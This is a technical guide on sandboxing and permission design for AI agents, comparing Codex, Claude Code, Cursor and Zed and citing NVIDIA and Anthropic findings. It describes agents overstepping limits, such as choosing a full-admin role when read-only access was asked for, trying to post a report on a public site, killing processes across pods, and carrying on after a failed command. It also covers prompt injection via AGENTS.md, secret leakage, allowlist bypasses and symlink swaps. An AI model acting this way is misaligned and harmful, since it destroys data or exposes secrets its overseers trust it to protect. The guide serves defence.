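workspace = open_directory("/home/ines/project/notes")
history   = open_directory("/home/ines/.assistant-history")
INSIDE    = BENEATH + NO_SYMLINKS + NO_XDEV

function replace_file(args, session, policy):
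    item = session.issued[args.file]     # folder, name and version

    # 1. The kernel finds the folder and the file, or refuses
    folder = openat2(workspace, item.folder, INSIDE)
    old    = openat2(folder, item.name, INSIDE)

    # 2. Check the open file
    require is_regular_file(old)
    require number_of_names(old) == 1
    require version(old) == item.version
    require policy.allows(session.user, "replace", item)
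    require not protected(item)

    # 3. Write the text to a new file in the same folder
    temp = random_name()
    new  = create_new(folder, temp, permissions_of(old))
    write(new, args.text)

    # 4. Exchange the two names in one step, and keep the old file
    exchange_names(folder, temp, item.name)
    move(folder, temp, history, unique_name())
```

The adapter never writes into the old file. If the computer crashes during step 3, the plan is intact and there is a stray file beside it. If Ines saves an edit between the version check and the exchange, her version goes into the history, where she can find it.

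`NO_SYMLINKS` blocks every symbolic link, including those that stay inside the workspace. This is stricter than the workspace boundary requires, and the Linux man-pages warn against using it indiscriminately because symbolic links are common on ordinary systems. The restriction is still worthwhile for writes. If `notes/todo` links to a settings file elsewhere in the same workspace, `RESOLVE_BENEATH` would allow the write, and a check for protected names would examine only the name `todo`.

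### Defaults for each operation

| Operation | Default | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read | Free in the folders the task needs, except files that hold keys or passwords | Ines cannot take back what the model has read |
| Create | Free in private folders, with a limit on size and number | She can delete a new file, but a full disk stops other programs |
| Overwrite | Free, if the adapter keeps the old version | Without a copy, the old text is gone |
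| Move or rename | Free within the workspace, into an existing folder and never onto an existing file | A move onto an existing name destroys the file that had it |
| Delete | To a trash folder, up to 20 files an hour; permanent deletion absent | A tidy folder does not require anything to be unrecoverable |
| Change permissions | Absent | One call can open a private file to other users or make a text file runnable |

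These defaults suit a folder that nobody else sees. Many people keep some of their work in folders that sync to colleagues or clients, so creating a file there also sends it to them. In those folders, the adapter should ask before it creates or overwrites anything.

A move therefore needs checks on both the source and the destination. If the assistant may read contracts and write to a folder shared with the supplier, moving a contract into that folder discloses it. One call to move or delete a directory can affect thousands of files, just as one call to delete a repeating event can remove many calendar entries. The ordinary move and delete operations should therefore accept only identifiers for single files.

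Permissions are also hard to change safely. The documentation of Go's `os.Root` warns that on Unix systems, if another process replaces the file with a link during the change, the change may apply to the link itself. Ines almost never needs her assistant to change permissions, and `replace_file` copies the old file's permissions.

### Narrow reading

It is a mistake to restrict reading less than writing, though developers tend to do so because reading doesn't change the disk. Ines's home directory, for example, contains the private key that logs her in to the company's servers. It also contains her browser's data, including cookies that keep her logged in to websites. Someone who copies such a cookie can often use her account without a password or a login code.

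Blocking the network inside the sandbox does not fully protect secrets, because the model can copy whatever a command prints into a later call to an adapter outside the sandbox. A common type of private key, Ed25519, depends on 256 secret bits. The title of a calendar event in the previous adapter can carry about 363 bits, so an attacker who could see the calendar could get the whole secret from one event. Broad read access is also dangerous without an attacker. If the assistant had only had access to the project's code, it would not have found the database password on Wednesday.

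Compilers and test runners need system libraries and settings from all over the computer, but very little from Ines's home directory. Compatibility with these tools is the main argument for broad read access. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a Codex rule, `:minimal`, that allows reading only the system paths common developer tools use. A developer can add the workspace and then deny files within it, such as the `.env` files where programs often keep passwords.

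Neither of the main developer agents reads this narrowly unless someone configures it to:

- **Claude Code.** With the shell sandbox off, which is the default, Anthropic's documentation says that `cat`, `grep`, `find` and similar commands run without a prompt in every mode. This includes commands that read outside the working directories, unless the user turns on a setting that blocks such reads. In auto mode a classifier may review them. Turning on the sandbox alone changes little, since its commands can read nearly the whole computer, but with the blocking setting they also lose the home directory and most other places that hold a user's files.
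- **Codex.** OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes both the read-only and the default mode simply as able to read files. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* reports that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on the computer whatever its configuration, although OpenAI's documentation said otherwise. Permission profiles, which include `:minimal`, are OpenAI's newer mechanism and still in beta.

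Duke's finding is a good reason to test any such setting. Ines's developer could put a file with a made-up password in her home directory and ask the agent to print it.

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by NVIDIA's AI red team, requires blocking writes outside the workspace but only recommends blocking reads there. Putting writes first makes sense for a coding agent with tightly restricted network access, because a write can lead to a sandbox escape, while there are few ways to send out a stolen key. It suits Ines's assistant less well, because that assistant could also send data out through its mailbox and calendar.

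### Files that other programs run

A workspace boundary doesn't control what happens to a file after the agent writes it. Git, for example, can run scripts called hooks from the project's `.git/hooks` folder whenever someone records a change. A hijacked agent could therefore repeat the startup-script attack without leaving the workspace by writing a hook that git later runs with Ines's full access. Settings files that name a command for an editor or an agent to start carry the same risk.

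*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported that the sandboxes of several coding agents had failed because programs outside the sandboxes trusted files that the agents had written.

Under NVIDIA's rule, an agent must not write to configuration files inside or outside the workspace, and the software should not offer the user the option to approve such a write. Only the user may change these files, by hand. The rule is this strict because a malicious settings file in a shared repository affects everyone who copies the repository. Removing the approval option also makes sense because many people approve dangerous commands, and a line in a settings file looks far more harmless than most of those commands did.

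Codex and Claude Code both protect some files, but not the same set. In its default mode, Codex keeps `.git` and the folders that hold its own configuration read-only. If `.git` is a file pointing to a directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too. Committing a change writes to `.git`, so the agent cannot commit without going outside these limits.

Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent commit changes and protects only the dangerous parts of `.git` (its hooks and configuration). Anthropic's list of protected files also includes Claude Code's own settings, shell startup files, the settings folders of two families of code editor, and files that would make git treat the working directory itself as a repository and use its configuration. Few adapter authors would have thought of the last item, and any list of forbidden files risks missing something similar. The list also falls short of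 NVIDIA's rule because it applies only to shell commands. In the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code's other tools can write to `.git` and to Claude Code's settings without approval.

An adapter for notes can avoid most of this by listing what it permits. If the assistant may create only `.md` or `.txt` files with names that start with a letter, it cannot create a hook or a `.bashrc`. It could still create `CLAUDE.md`, a text file that Claude Code reads as standing instructions. NVIDIA recommends protecting such files because they give an attacker lasting influence over the agent, so the adapter should block those names as well.

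Neither approach works well for build scripts. These scripts contain the commands that turn source code into a finished program, so they run with the full access of whoever starts the build. But developers often ask an agent to change them, and an agent that couldn't do so would be useless for many tasks. The safer arrangement is to let the agent edit the scripts, run every build in a sandbox, and have someone read the changes before a build runs anywhere else.

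### Snapshots, trash and review

None of these limits prevents a permitted change from being wrong, so the adapter also has to make changes reversible.

A snapshot records the whole workspace at one moment. Some file systems can take one almost instantly because the snapshot shares unchanged data with the current files. It uses extra space only as those files change. A program outside the sandbox can take a snapshot before each task, and the agent must not have permission to delete it.

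Version control can undo some of the changes an agent makes to files. Git can restore any committed version of a file, but it cannot restore notes that were never added to the repository or edits made since the last commit. When Codex starts in a folder under version control, it suggests its default mode, which lets it edit files. Elsewhere, it suggests read-only mode. This advice is sensible, but a folder under version control may still contain a week of uncommitted work. Recovery also depends on protecting the `.git` folder, because an agent that can delete it can delete the history stored there.

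A trash folder makes it possible to recover files lost between snapshots. Instead of deleting a file, the adapter moves it to a directory that the agent cannot reach, as `replace_file` does with old versions. If the adapter keeps only the last ten versions of each file, eleven careless overwrites will remove the original from the trash. Keeping everything for 30 days avoids this but can fill the disk, so the adapter should refuse further changes when the trash reaches its size limit.

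For larger jobs, the agent can work on a copy, and Ines can review the differences before a program outside the sandbox copies them into the real folder. She is unlikely to read 4,000 changed lines carefully, so the program can list deletions, build scripts and protected files first. It should copy the exact versions she reviewed, in case the agent has changed the files since. Working on a copy also delays the harm from a bad build script, because nothing outside the sandbox runs the script until she has had a chance to see it.

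An ordinary request to an AI agent can destroy files. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI on Windows, asked it to move the contents of a test folder into a new one. By his account, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. When the destination folder does not exist, the Windows move command gives the file that folder's name instead. Each file the agent moved therefore took the same name and overwrote the one before it, leaving only the last.

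Each of those commands was a move Gupta had asked for, so a workspace boundary would have allowed them, and an approval prompt would have shown him nothing odd. The table's default for moves would have stopped the first command, because the adapter requires an existing folder and could not have issued an identifier for one that was never created. A snapshot taken before the task would have let him restore the files even if the agent had moved them through a shell.

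## Shell access in developer agents

The file system adapter accepts a move only if it has issued identifiers for both items named in the request, whereas a shell runs the line of text it is given. Developer agents usually get a shell because programming requires so many compilers, test runners and search tools that nobody could write a typed operation for each one.

### A command is a program

Suppose Ines's developer tries anyway and offers the agent one operation, `run_tests()`, with no arguments. The operation runs the test files in the workspace, which the agent writes, so a hijacked agent can put any instructions in a test and then run them. The call itself carries none of the model's output, compared with 12.6 bits for a call to `move_message`, but the agent can still supply free text through the test file.

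Ordinary shell commands work the same way. `npm test` looks like a fixed phrase, but npm, the package manager for JavaScript, looks up the word "test" in a project file called `package.json` and runs whatever text it finds there. If the file contains this line, `npm test` prints today's date:

```json
"scripts": { "test": "date" }
```

Many common programs can start other programs. The search tool `find` can run a command on each file it finds, and `git` has an option that runs a program the caller names. An agent allowed to run one of these can therefore run almost any program.

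A cleverer checker can't fully solve this. Computer scientists proved in the 1950s that no program can determine, for every possible script, what running it would do. A checker can refuse any command it can't analyze, as LeanGuard did with 2,728 shell commands, but an agent under that rule loses most of what it needs a shell for. NVIDIA also notes that software that inspects tool calls can check a command before it starts but can't monitor the processes the command goes on to create. The operating system can monitor those processes, so it is the right place to enforce the limit.

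### Lists of allowed and forbidden commands

If a developer forbids every command that begins with `date`, other commands can still print the date on a typical Linux computer.

| Command | Why the rule misses it |
| --- | --- |
| `date` | It doesn't |
| `/bin/date` | The text begins with a slash |
| `sh -c date` | A second shell starts the program |
| `find . -maxdepth 0 -exec date \;` | `find` starts the program |
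| `python3 -c "import time; print(time.ctime())"` | Python prints the date without using `date` at all |

Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, gives a similar list for a rule that bans `git` and concludes that no set of such rules could match a sandbox.

With a list of permitted commands, the agent has to ask before running any command whose text doesn't match the list, which is safe. The list fails when a command matches but does more than its name suggests, as `npm test` does. A permitted program may also take its instructions from a setting that the checker doesn't inspect. Docker reports that the security company Pillar used such a setting to run a command in the code editor Cursor even with an empty allowlist, and that Cursor now describes the list as best-effort.

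Claude Code takes several precautions when it matches the text of a command against its permission rules. It splits a compound command into its parts and requires permission for each one. It ignores harmless prefixes, such as `timeout 30`, and checks the command that follows. It prompts the user before running `find` with an unquoted `*`, because the shell replaces the `*` with file names, and a file might be named `-delete`. It also prompts the user whenever it can't parse a command. Even so, Anthropic says that a rule against a command covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". For example, a rule against `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing.

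Lists are still useful for three jobs. They let routine commands run without a prompt. They catch accidents, since an agent that has simply made a mistake will usually write the command in its ordinary form. Lecture slides from UT Austin also describe them as guardrails against accidents. Finally, they can specify which commands may run outside the sandbox, although each such entry needs as much care as a grant of full access. NVIDIA regards lists as a backup in case someone has misconfigured the sandbox.

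A rule that denies the whole `Bash` tool is much stronger. Claude Code removes the tool from the model's context, so the model can't call it. Removing the tool is safer than forbidding its use, but it leaves the agent without a shell.

### What has gone wrong

Many agents treat a repository file called `AGENTS.md` as standing instructions. Zed describes a developer who asks an agent to review a stranger's proposed change, which includes an altered `AGENTS.md` telling the agent to upload a secret key. Zed says this has already happened but doesn't identify a victim. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (2026) draws on six months of security tests, in which testers got agents to edit their own `AGENT.md` and memory files, including adding text that presented the testers as authorised users. Making instruction files read-only prevents such edits but doesn't help with a file that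 arrives already altered, so the agent should review strangers' code without access to the network or secrets.

The same testers found credentials in most of the places where command-line programs leave them, including settings files, the history of typed commands and environment variables (values that a program inherits when it starts). Engineers often put secrets in environment variables to keep them off the disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when a container runs only its owner's code, but an agent with a shell can print every variable. Even when the testers could not connect out to the network, they often got the agent to reveal the secrets in its chat replies over several messages. Some of these agents held one employee's credentials and answered anyone on the company network. NVIDIA recommends limiting who can talk to the agent, keeping lasting secrets out of its environment, and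 using a credential broker that issues short-lived tokens.

Installing a package can run its author's code before anyone uses the package. NVIDIA's testers published a harmful library at a web address and asked agents to install it, and their code ran during the installation. A model that reviews commands can't easily tell such an attack from normal work, because developers install packages all the time. NVIDIA recommends allowing installation only from package repositories that the company has validated. Packages in a trusted repository can still become harmful, so the installation should also run in a sandbox.

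A file that the agent wrote can cause damage after the session ends if a program outside the sandbox trusts it. Cohen and colleagues reported failures of this kind in July 2026. Making settings files read-only prevents the most common cases. Deleting the environment after each task removes whatever the agent left there, but somebody still has to review what it wrote into the project.

Production systems, which serve a company's customers or run its main work, are at risk whenever a developer's login reaches them. Anthropic (2026) describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control. When a third couldn't upload a report to an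 internal drive, it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic's model reviewer stopped all three. Even without a reviewer, a narrower login would have stopped the first two, and an egress allowlist (a list of permitted network destinations) would have stopped the third.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in customer sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates don't apply to sessions in general, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The figures do show that such harm happens in real use even when a person approves the actions.

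An agent can destroy files by mistake, without an attacker or a production login. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta lost his test files to a series of ordinary move commands, which a rule against the deletion command `rm` would have allowed. The useful control in such cases is being able to recover the files. OpenAI advises developers to give the agent its own branch, start with no uncommitted changes, and commit often so that they can undo small steps.

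### From a full shell to isolated models

Some tasks that seem to need a shell can be done without one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that searches for files and acts on them, for example by finding "all tax-related PDF files" and moving them into a folder called Taxes. They assume the attacker controls the name and contents of at least one file. Suppose Ines has 300 PDFs, one of them from the supplier.

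With a full shell, the assistant can in principle do everything the developer asks. But text in any file it reads could make it run any command, and even without an attack it might delete many files by mistake. Restricting it to a few commands such as `find` doesn't remove the risk, because a program that inserts a file's name into a command without sanitizing it may run part of the name as a command.

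Asking Ines to confirm each command makes the assistant tedious to use, since she would see dozens of lines that mean little to anyone who doesn't use a shell. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also expect that an attacker could easily disguise a harmful command as an innocent one, so the prompts would add less security than they seem to.

Under the action-selector pattern, the model only picks from predefined actions and doesn't read files, so hostile text in a file can't reach it. But this gives up the reason for using a model, which is its ability to interpret what files contain. For example, an action that moves every PDF with "tax" in its name would miss a tax document called `scan_0412.pdf`.

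A fixed plan, such as one that uses only `find` and `mv` (which moves files), restores some flexibility if the choice of commands doesn't depend on what the assistant finds. Hostile text could still make the assistant use these two commands to find Ines's contracts and move them to a public network drive. The file adapter would block this because it accepts only private folders as destinations, whereas `mv` accepts any path.

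The strongest design uses the map-reduce pattern. A separate model call for each PDF decides whether the file concerns tax and may answer only "true" or "false". Ordinary code then moves the files marked "true". The supplier's PDF can affect only its own true-or-false answer, so at worst it ends up in the Taxes folder when it doesn't belong there. That could still matter if Ines sends the folder to her accountant, who then opens the file.

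This design suits sorting, where every answer comes from a short list. It is less suited to another of the paper's examples, identifying songs and renaming them by artist and title, because a title is free text. It doesn't suit programming. When Ines asks the agent to make a failing test pass, the answer is new code, which no list could contain in advance. Developer agents therefore keep their shells, and their makers limit what the commands can reach.

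### Codex's modes and network rules

Codex has two independent settings. One fixes what a command can do, and the other fixes when Codex must stop and ask. OpenAI describes three sandbox modes:

| Sandbox mode | Files | Commands | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `read-only` | Reads; asks before editing | Asks first | Asks first |
| `workspace-write` (the usual default) | Reads; edits inside the workspace | Runs routine ones | Off |
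| `danger-full-access` | No limits | No limits | Open |

The approval setting also has three main values. With `untrusted`, Codex asks before running any command outside a small trusted set. With `on-request`, it works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go outside. With `never`, it doesn't ask. Turning off approval questions does not widen the sandbox, so `never` with `read-only` gives an agent that can only read, which is useful for unattended automatic checks. Combining `never` with `danger-full-access` leaves neither a sandbox nor approval questions to restrict the agent.

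Programs that a command starts inherit the sandbox's limits, so the tricks in the `date` table achieve nothing against it.

Network access needs more attention from the user because two settings control it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, `network_access` determines whether commands can use the network, and `network_proxy` restricts where they can connect. The proxy has no effect while `network_access` is off, but turning on `network_access` without the proxy gives every command unrestricted network access.

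With both on, the list of allowed domains starts empty, and a rule that denies a domain overrides any rule that allows it. Like Claude Code's proxy, Codex's proxy blocks domains that resolve to local addresses, but OpenAI calls this check best-effort. An attacker who controls a domain could make it resolve to a public address when the proxy checks it and a local one when the command connects. OpenAI advises anyone worried about this to enforce the limit at a lower level too, for example with a firewall.

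Codex can also search the web when the commands it runs have no network access. By default, the search returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains, so an attacker can't alter a page at the moment the agent reads it. The index could still contain a hostile page, and OpenAI tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

Many companies run development tools in containers, where Codex's own sandbox may fail to start. OpenAI advises using the container as the boundary and running Codex inside it with full access. A malicious project can then steal anything in the container, including Codex's login, so OpenAI limits this advice to trusted repositories.

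### Removing secrets before the agent starts

The cloud version of Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages, and it divides each task into two phases. Suppose Ines's project depends on a package from a password-protected private store.

1. In the setup phase, a script installs the packages. It has the network and the password.
2. Codex removes the secrets that the user configured for the environment.
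3. In the agent phase, the model starts work. It is offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

Deleting a password once the task no longer needs it prevents a hijacked agent from revealing it later. This is simpler than using a credential broker, and it works for any secret that the task needs only at the beginning.

The arrangement protects against the agent but not against harmful packages. Their installation code runs during setup, when both the secrets and the network are available, so it could take the password before the model reads any input. Ines's developer should give the setup phase only a password for downloading packages, and should check that the script doesn't leave a copy in a settings file.

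After step 2, the agent also can't do some work, such as running a test that has to log in to a payment service. The developer can replace the service with a simulated one or let the agent reach it through a broker.

### How OpenAI runs Codex internally

In May 2026 OpenAI published parts of the configuration its own staff use. Administrators allow only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes, so an employee can't choose full access. These requirements come from a central service or files on the computer, and users can't override them. A model reviewer handles most requests to leave the sandbox.

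The published network list allows OpenAI's domains and Microsoft's login page, and it blocks `pastebin.com`, where anyone can post text. Unfamiliar domains require approval. Codex may connect to services on the employee's own computer, which developers need for testing. Web searches use only OpenAI's index. The operating system's protected store holds Codex's login and those of its MCP servers.

A few commands may run outside the sandbox without approval. The published examples allow staff to view proposed code changes on GitHub and to inspect Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, with `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`. These commands don't change anything, but `kubectl get` can print stored passwords if the employee's role permits it.

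The configuration also makes the whole `~/development` folder writable. This means fewer prompts for someone who works on several projects, but it lets an agent that has read hostile text in one project change code in another. Ines keeps contracts next to her code, so she should grant access to one project folder at a time.

OpenAI records user requests, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections. When other security software reports something odd on a computer, a second AI agent reads the record and suggests whether the cause was normal behaviour, a harmless mistake or a real problem. The security team then reviews its answer. The record can help because ordinary logs show that a process started, but not what the user had asked for. The record also contains source code and private requests, and Codex does not export these logs by default.

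### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's guidance of January 2026 applies to any developer agent. It requires three controls, which together block the simple attacks that its testers have seen in practice:

- Connections only to known destinations, with manual approval for others. Lookups of domain names should go only to trusted servers, because a lookup can itself carry stolen data.
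- No writing outside the workspace.
- No writing to the agent's configuration files anywhere.

The recommended controls deal with what remains:

- Block reads outside the workspace.
- Put the whole editor in the sandbox, along with its hooks and local MCP servers.
- Run the agent in a virtual machine.
- Ask again every time an action would break the limits.
- Supply only the secrets that the task needs.
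- Rebuild the environment regularly, for example once a week for a virtual machine, because old code and passwords build up in it.

NVIDIA arranges access in four tiers. The top tier contains company-wide prohibitions, and no user can approve exceptions to them. The second lets the agent read and write in its workspace, except for configuration files. The third allows specific exceptions, such as reading the one key a project needs. The fourth blocks everything else until the user approves a particular case.

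NVIDIA and OpenAI disagree about whether one approval should cover later actions. OpenAI lets its staff approve a type of action for a whole session. NVIDIA says that software should never save an approval, because approval of a legitimate change to a startup file would then also allow a later malicious one. But asking every time means more prompts and therefore more fatigue. Developers can combine the two positions by sorting actions by their consequences. Session-long approval does little harm for downloads from one package server, but every write outside the workspace should need new approval.

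NVIDIA's evidence comes from its own tests, and the company doesn't publish how many agents it tested or how often each control worked. But its testers say that tight network limits slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable.

### Defaults of four developer agents

Most people never change default settings. The table shows how four developer agents treat shell commands on a user's own computer by default, according to their makers.

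| Agent | Is the sandbox on without being asked for? | Network for shell commands | Reading outside the workspace | Who decides on riskier actions | As of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | Yes | Off | Allowed | The user | 2026 |
| Claude Code | No | The user's own | Allowed | A model reviewer | October 2026 |
| Cursor | Yes, for commands that can run in it | Nearly 100 built-in domains | Allowed | A model reviewer, then the user | October 2026 |
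| Zed | Yes | Off | Allowed | The user | Version 1.14 |

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows. Since version 2.1.283, all interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode by default. If Anthropic's reviewer wrongly approves a command while the sandbox is off, the command runs with access to everything the user can reach. In Cursor, a similar mistake has that effect only if the command was going to run outside the sandbox. Anthropic says that its reviewer is not an isolation boundary.

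Cursor's current default dates from May 2026, according to its *Run Modes*. Cursor allows more network access than Codex or Zed does. Its built-in list of allowed domains lets common package managers work without prompts, but the list includes GitHub and Google's cloud services, which attackers can also use. A stricter setting allows only the domains on the user's own list. Since October 2026, Cursor has also offered a mode in which the agent needs the user's approval to read files outside the workspace.

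Zed's sandbox covers the terminal and the tool that fetches web pages, but not the tool that edits files. The agent can ask for more access, except to write to `.git`. It must give a reason, and the user decides whether to allow it.

All four agents can read files outside the workspace by default, so none meets NVIDIA's recommendation on read access. A user who keeps passwords in her home directory has to change a setting, whichever agent she uses, to keep it from reading them.

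### A default profile for a shell

Ines's developer could start from this profile, which lets the agent run any command inside the sandbox and limits what the command can reach.

| Resource | Default | Who may widen it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project files | Read and write, in a copy under version control | Ines, one folder at a time |
| Git hooks, settings and instruction files | Read-only | Nobody through the agent; Ines edits them by hand |
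| The rest of the home directory | Hidden | Ines, for one file and one task |
| System libraries and compilers | Read-only | The administrator |
| Network | Off | Ines, for one host and one task; the administrator, for a permanent list |
| Packages | Installed during setup, from the company's approved source | The administrator |
| Secrets | None in the environment; a broker adds them to approved requests | The administrator |
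| Production systems | No login and no connection | Nobody through the shell; a person makes the change, or a typed adapter does |
| Time, memory and number of processes | Capped | Ines |
| Running a command outside the sandbox | Absent | The administrator, for an exact command |

The last column matters as much as the defaults. The settings that widen a limit must be stored where neither the agent nor the repository can change them. Claude Code follows this rule for its file limits. A project's settings can't switch them off, so a repository that Ines downloads can't remove the protection she has set up. In Cursor, the project's sandbox file takes priority over the user's, so a downloaded repository could bring its own list of permitted domains unless a team policy overrules it.

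Cursor also suggests that users ask the agent to edit its reviewer's instruction file. The suggested request makes the reviewer stricter, but edits to the same file can also make it more lenient, so Ines should write the file by hand.

An administrator's settings can also have gaps, because Claude Code usually combines an administrator's list with a developer's, which lets the developer add entries. Administrators can lock the lists of network domains and readable paths. As of June 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* described no such lock for the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. Claude Code now ignores a repository's entries on that list if the administrator requires the sandbox.

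An agent can also get around an approval by swapping a folder for a link. In an attack that Zed describes, the user agrees to let the agent write to a harmless folder, and just afterward the agent replaces that folder with a link to her home directory. Zed's sandbox detects the swap and doesn't run the command.

On Wednesday, the agent in this profile would find no password in Ines's home directory and no route to the shared database. It would report that one test needs a database and stop. The developer could then add an empty test database to the sandbox, which the agent can wipe any number of times.

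## What typed tools cost in usefulness

Suppose Ines asks her assistant to list the clients who have not answered an email in two weeks, largest contracts first. An agent with a shell and access to her data could write a short program to do this. An agent with typed tools needs operations for searching sent mail, matching replies and reading contract values, and it may have to make hundreds of calls. If any of those operations is missing, it cannot finish. Some researchers therefore argue that agents should have a shell inside a strong sandbox instead of typed tools.

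### The argument for a sandboxed shell

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, make most of this argument for business software. In full, it has four premises:

1. Models know the shell well, because their training data includes decades of manuals, tutorials and code.
2. A catalogue covers only the requests its author foresaw, while a shell can use everything a service offers to programs.
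3. One command can process hundreds of records and keep the intermediate results in a file, whereas typed calls usually send each result through the model.
4. A sandbox limits every command, so nobody has to predict what the agent will run.

If all four hold, a sandboxed shell is more useful than typed tools and no more dangerous.

The first premise comes from Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, whose reasoning Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) report in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*. The premise does not hold for every task. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) offered models the same operations either as typed tools or as written commands. Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% with commands and 20.1% with typed tools on simulated household tasks, but 59.5% with commands and 64.4% with typed tools on simulated shopping tasks.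 The commands came from a fixed set and gave the model no extra permissions, so a developer could try offering an adapter's operations as commands without making the adapter less strict.

The evidence for the second premise is stronger. Bechard and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow tested a ready-made MCP server for the company's platform. It had 83 tools, but none for ordering from the service catalogue or reading a dashboard chart. Gaps like these ruled out 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks.

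A shell can also help with work other than programming. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave seven models a sandboxed computer for problems in science, mathematics and long documents. Most of the stronger models improved in most subjects, but the smallest model's mathematics score fell by 13.5 percentage points. The study compared them with models that had no tools, so it does not show that a shell is better than typed tools.

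### What a sandbox cannot limit

The fourth premise is true of the computer the commands run on, but Ines's mailbox is on a remote server. If the agent has her mail login and can connect to that server, one command can delete ten years of mail without breaking any of the sandbox's limits. The same goes for a remote database. A credential broker that checks only the destination would not stop either command.

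Bechard and colleagues accept much of this reply. In one set of ServiceNow runs, 97.3% of their agent's tool calls used `curl`, a program that sends web requests. They conclude that it is better to restrict the credential than the command line, because an agent that cannot run `curl` can write a short script that does the same thing. They recommend accounts with limited roles, read-only credentials for tasks that only retrieve data, and a proxy that holds the credential and permits only certain requests. They did not test these controls, and their own agents could read the credentials they used.

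Limited credentials work only if the service offers suitable ones, and no Gmail permission allows drafting without also allowing sending. A proxy that inspects each request can fill such gaps, but it then acts as an adapter, and somebody has to decide which requests it permits. The agent can still use the shell to process data, but no longer has unrestricted access to the mailbox through it.

Typed tools can also fail to limit what a credential can do. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, agents without a suitable tool used another to create a script on the server that could run any code with the account's full privileges. That one tool made the catalogue almost as permissive as a shell, and the resulting actions were harder to audit.

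### The Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon study

In September 2026, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University published a direct comparison of typed tools and shells. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with five interfaces:

- typed tools alone;
- typed tools and Bash, a common shell;
- Bash alone;
- Bash with a permanent folder where the agent could save programs it wrote and reuse them in later tasks;
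- programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a restricted program that can act only through typed tools.

The researchers used two collections of tasks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company where agents write code, use four office services and consult coworkers played by GPT-5. The researchers ran 174 of its tasks with a catalogue of 60 typed tools. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Most of these tasks involve answering questions from shared files. The catalogue for APEX-Agents had 20 typed tools.

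Scores in both collections include partial credit. The tables show 95% confidence intervals in brackets, followed by the average number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) and the estimated cost per task.

**TheAgentCompany**

| Interface | Opus 4.8 score | Tokens; cost | GPT-5.5 score | Tokens; cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typed tools | 44.9% (38.7–51.0) | 945,000; $1.20 | 45.3% (39.3–51.3) | 465,000; $0.66 |
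| Typed tools and shell | 67.2% (61.3–73.0) | 569,000; $0.55 | 66.3% (60.3–72.2) | 508,000; $0.60 |
| Shell | 69.4% (63.7–74.9) | 264,000; $0.37 | 67.1% (61.4–72.7) | 377,000; $0.56 |
| Shell and saved programs | 67.1% (61.2–72.7) | 249,000; $0.35 | 66.4% (61.0–71.8) | 436,000; $0.61 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9% (46.8–59.1) | 406,000; $0.64 | 45.1% (39.2–51.2) | 242,000; $0.54 |

**APEX-Agents**

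| Interface | Opus 4.8 score | Tokens; cost | GPT-5.5 score | Tokens; cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typed tools | 41.1% (37.4–44.8) | 397,000; $0.73 | 39.8% (36.1–43.4) | 328,000; $0.52 |
| Typed tools and shell | 47.2% (43.5–50.8) | 396,000; $0.60 | 45.5% (41.8–49.3) | 257,000; $0.42 |
| Shell | 48.5% (44.9–52.2) | 215,000; $0.48 | 44.6% (40.8–48.3) | 176,000; $0.40 |
| Shell and saved programs | 46.9% (43.3–50.7) | 237,000; $0.50 | 45.9% (42.2–49.7) | 228,000; $0.44 |
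| Programmatic tool calling | 40.1% (36.5–43.7) | 337,000; $0.61 | 37.8% (34.2–41.5) | 256,000; $0.48 |

Agents with only a shell outscored agents with only typed tools in all four comparisons, by 24.5 and 21.8 points in TheAgentCompany and by 7.4 and 4.8 points in APEX-Agents. They also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. One reason may be that a shell can repeat an operation many times within one command. In TheAgentCompany, 16.2% of the calls by agents with only typed tools exactly repeated an earlier call, compared with 0.3% for agents with only a shell.

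Some of the intervals for APEX-Agents overlap, but comparing the interfaces task by task gives a clearer result. Averaged over both models, the shell led typed tools by 6.2 points, with an interval from 3.6 to 8.7. The shell did better in 220 of the 960 pairs of runs, typed tools did better in 144, and the rest were ties. In TheAgentCompany, the shell did better in 161 of 348 pairs and worse in 15.

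With shell access, Opus 4.8 fully solved 50.6% of the tasks in TheAgentCompany, about twice its rate with typed tools alone (24.1%). Adding typed tools to the shell brought no detectable improvement.

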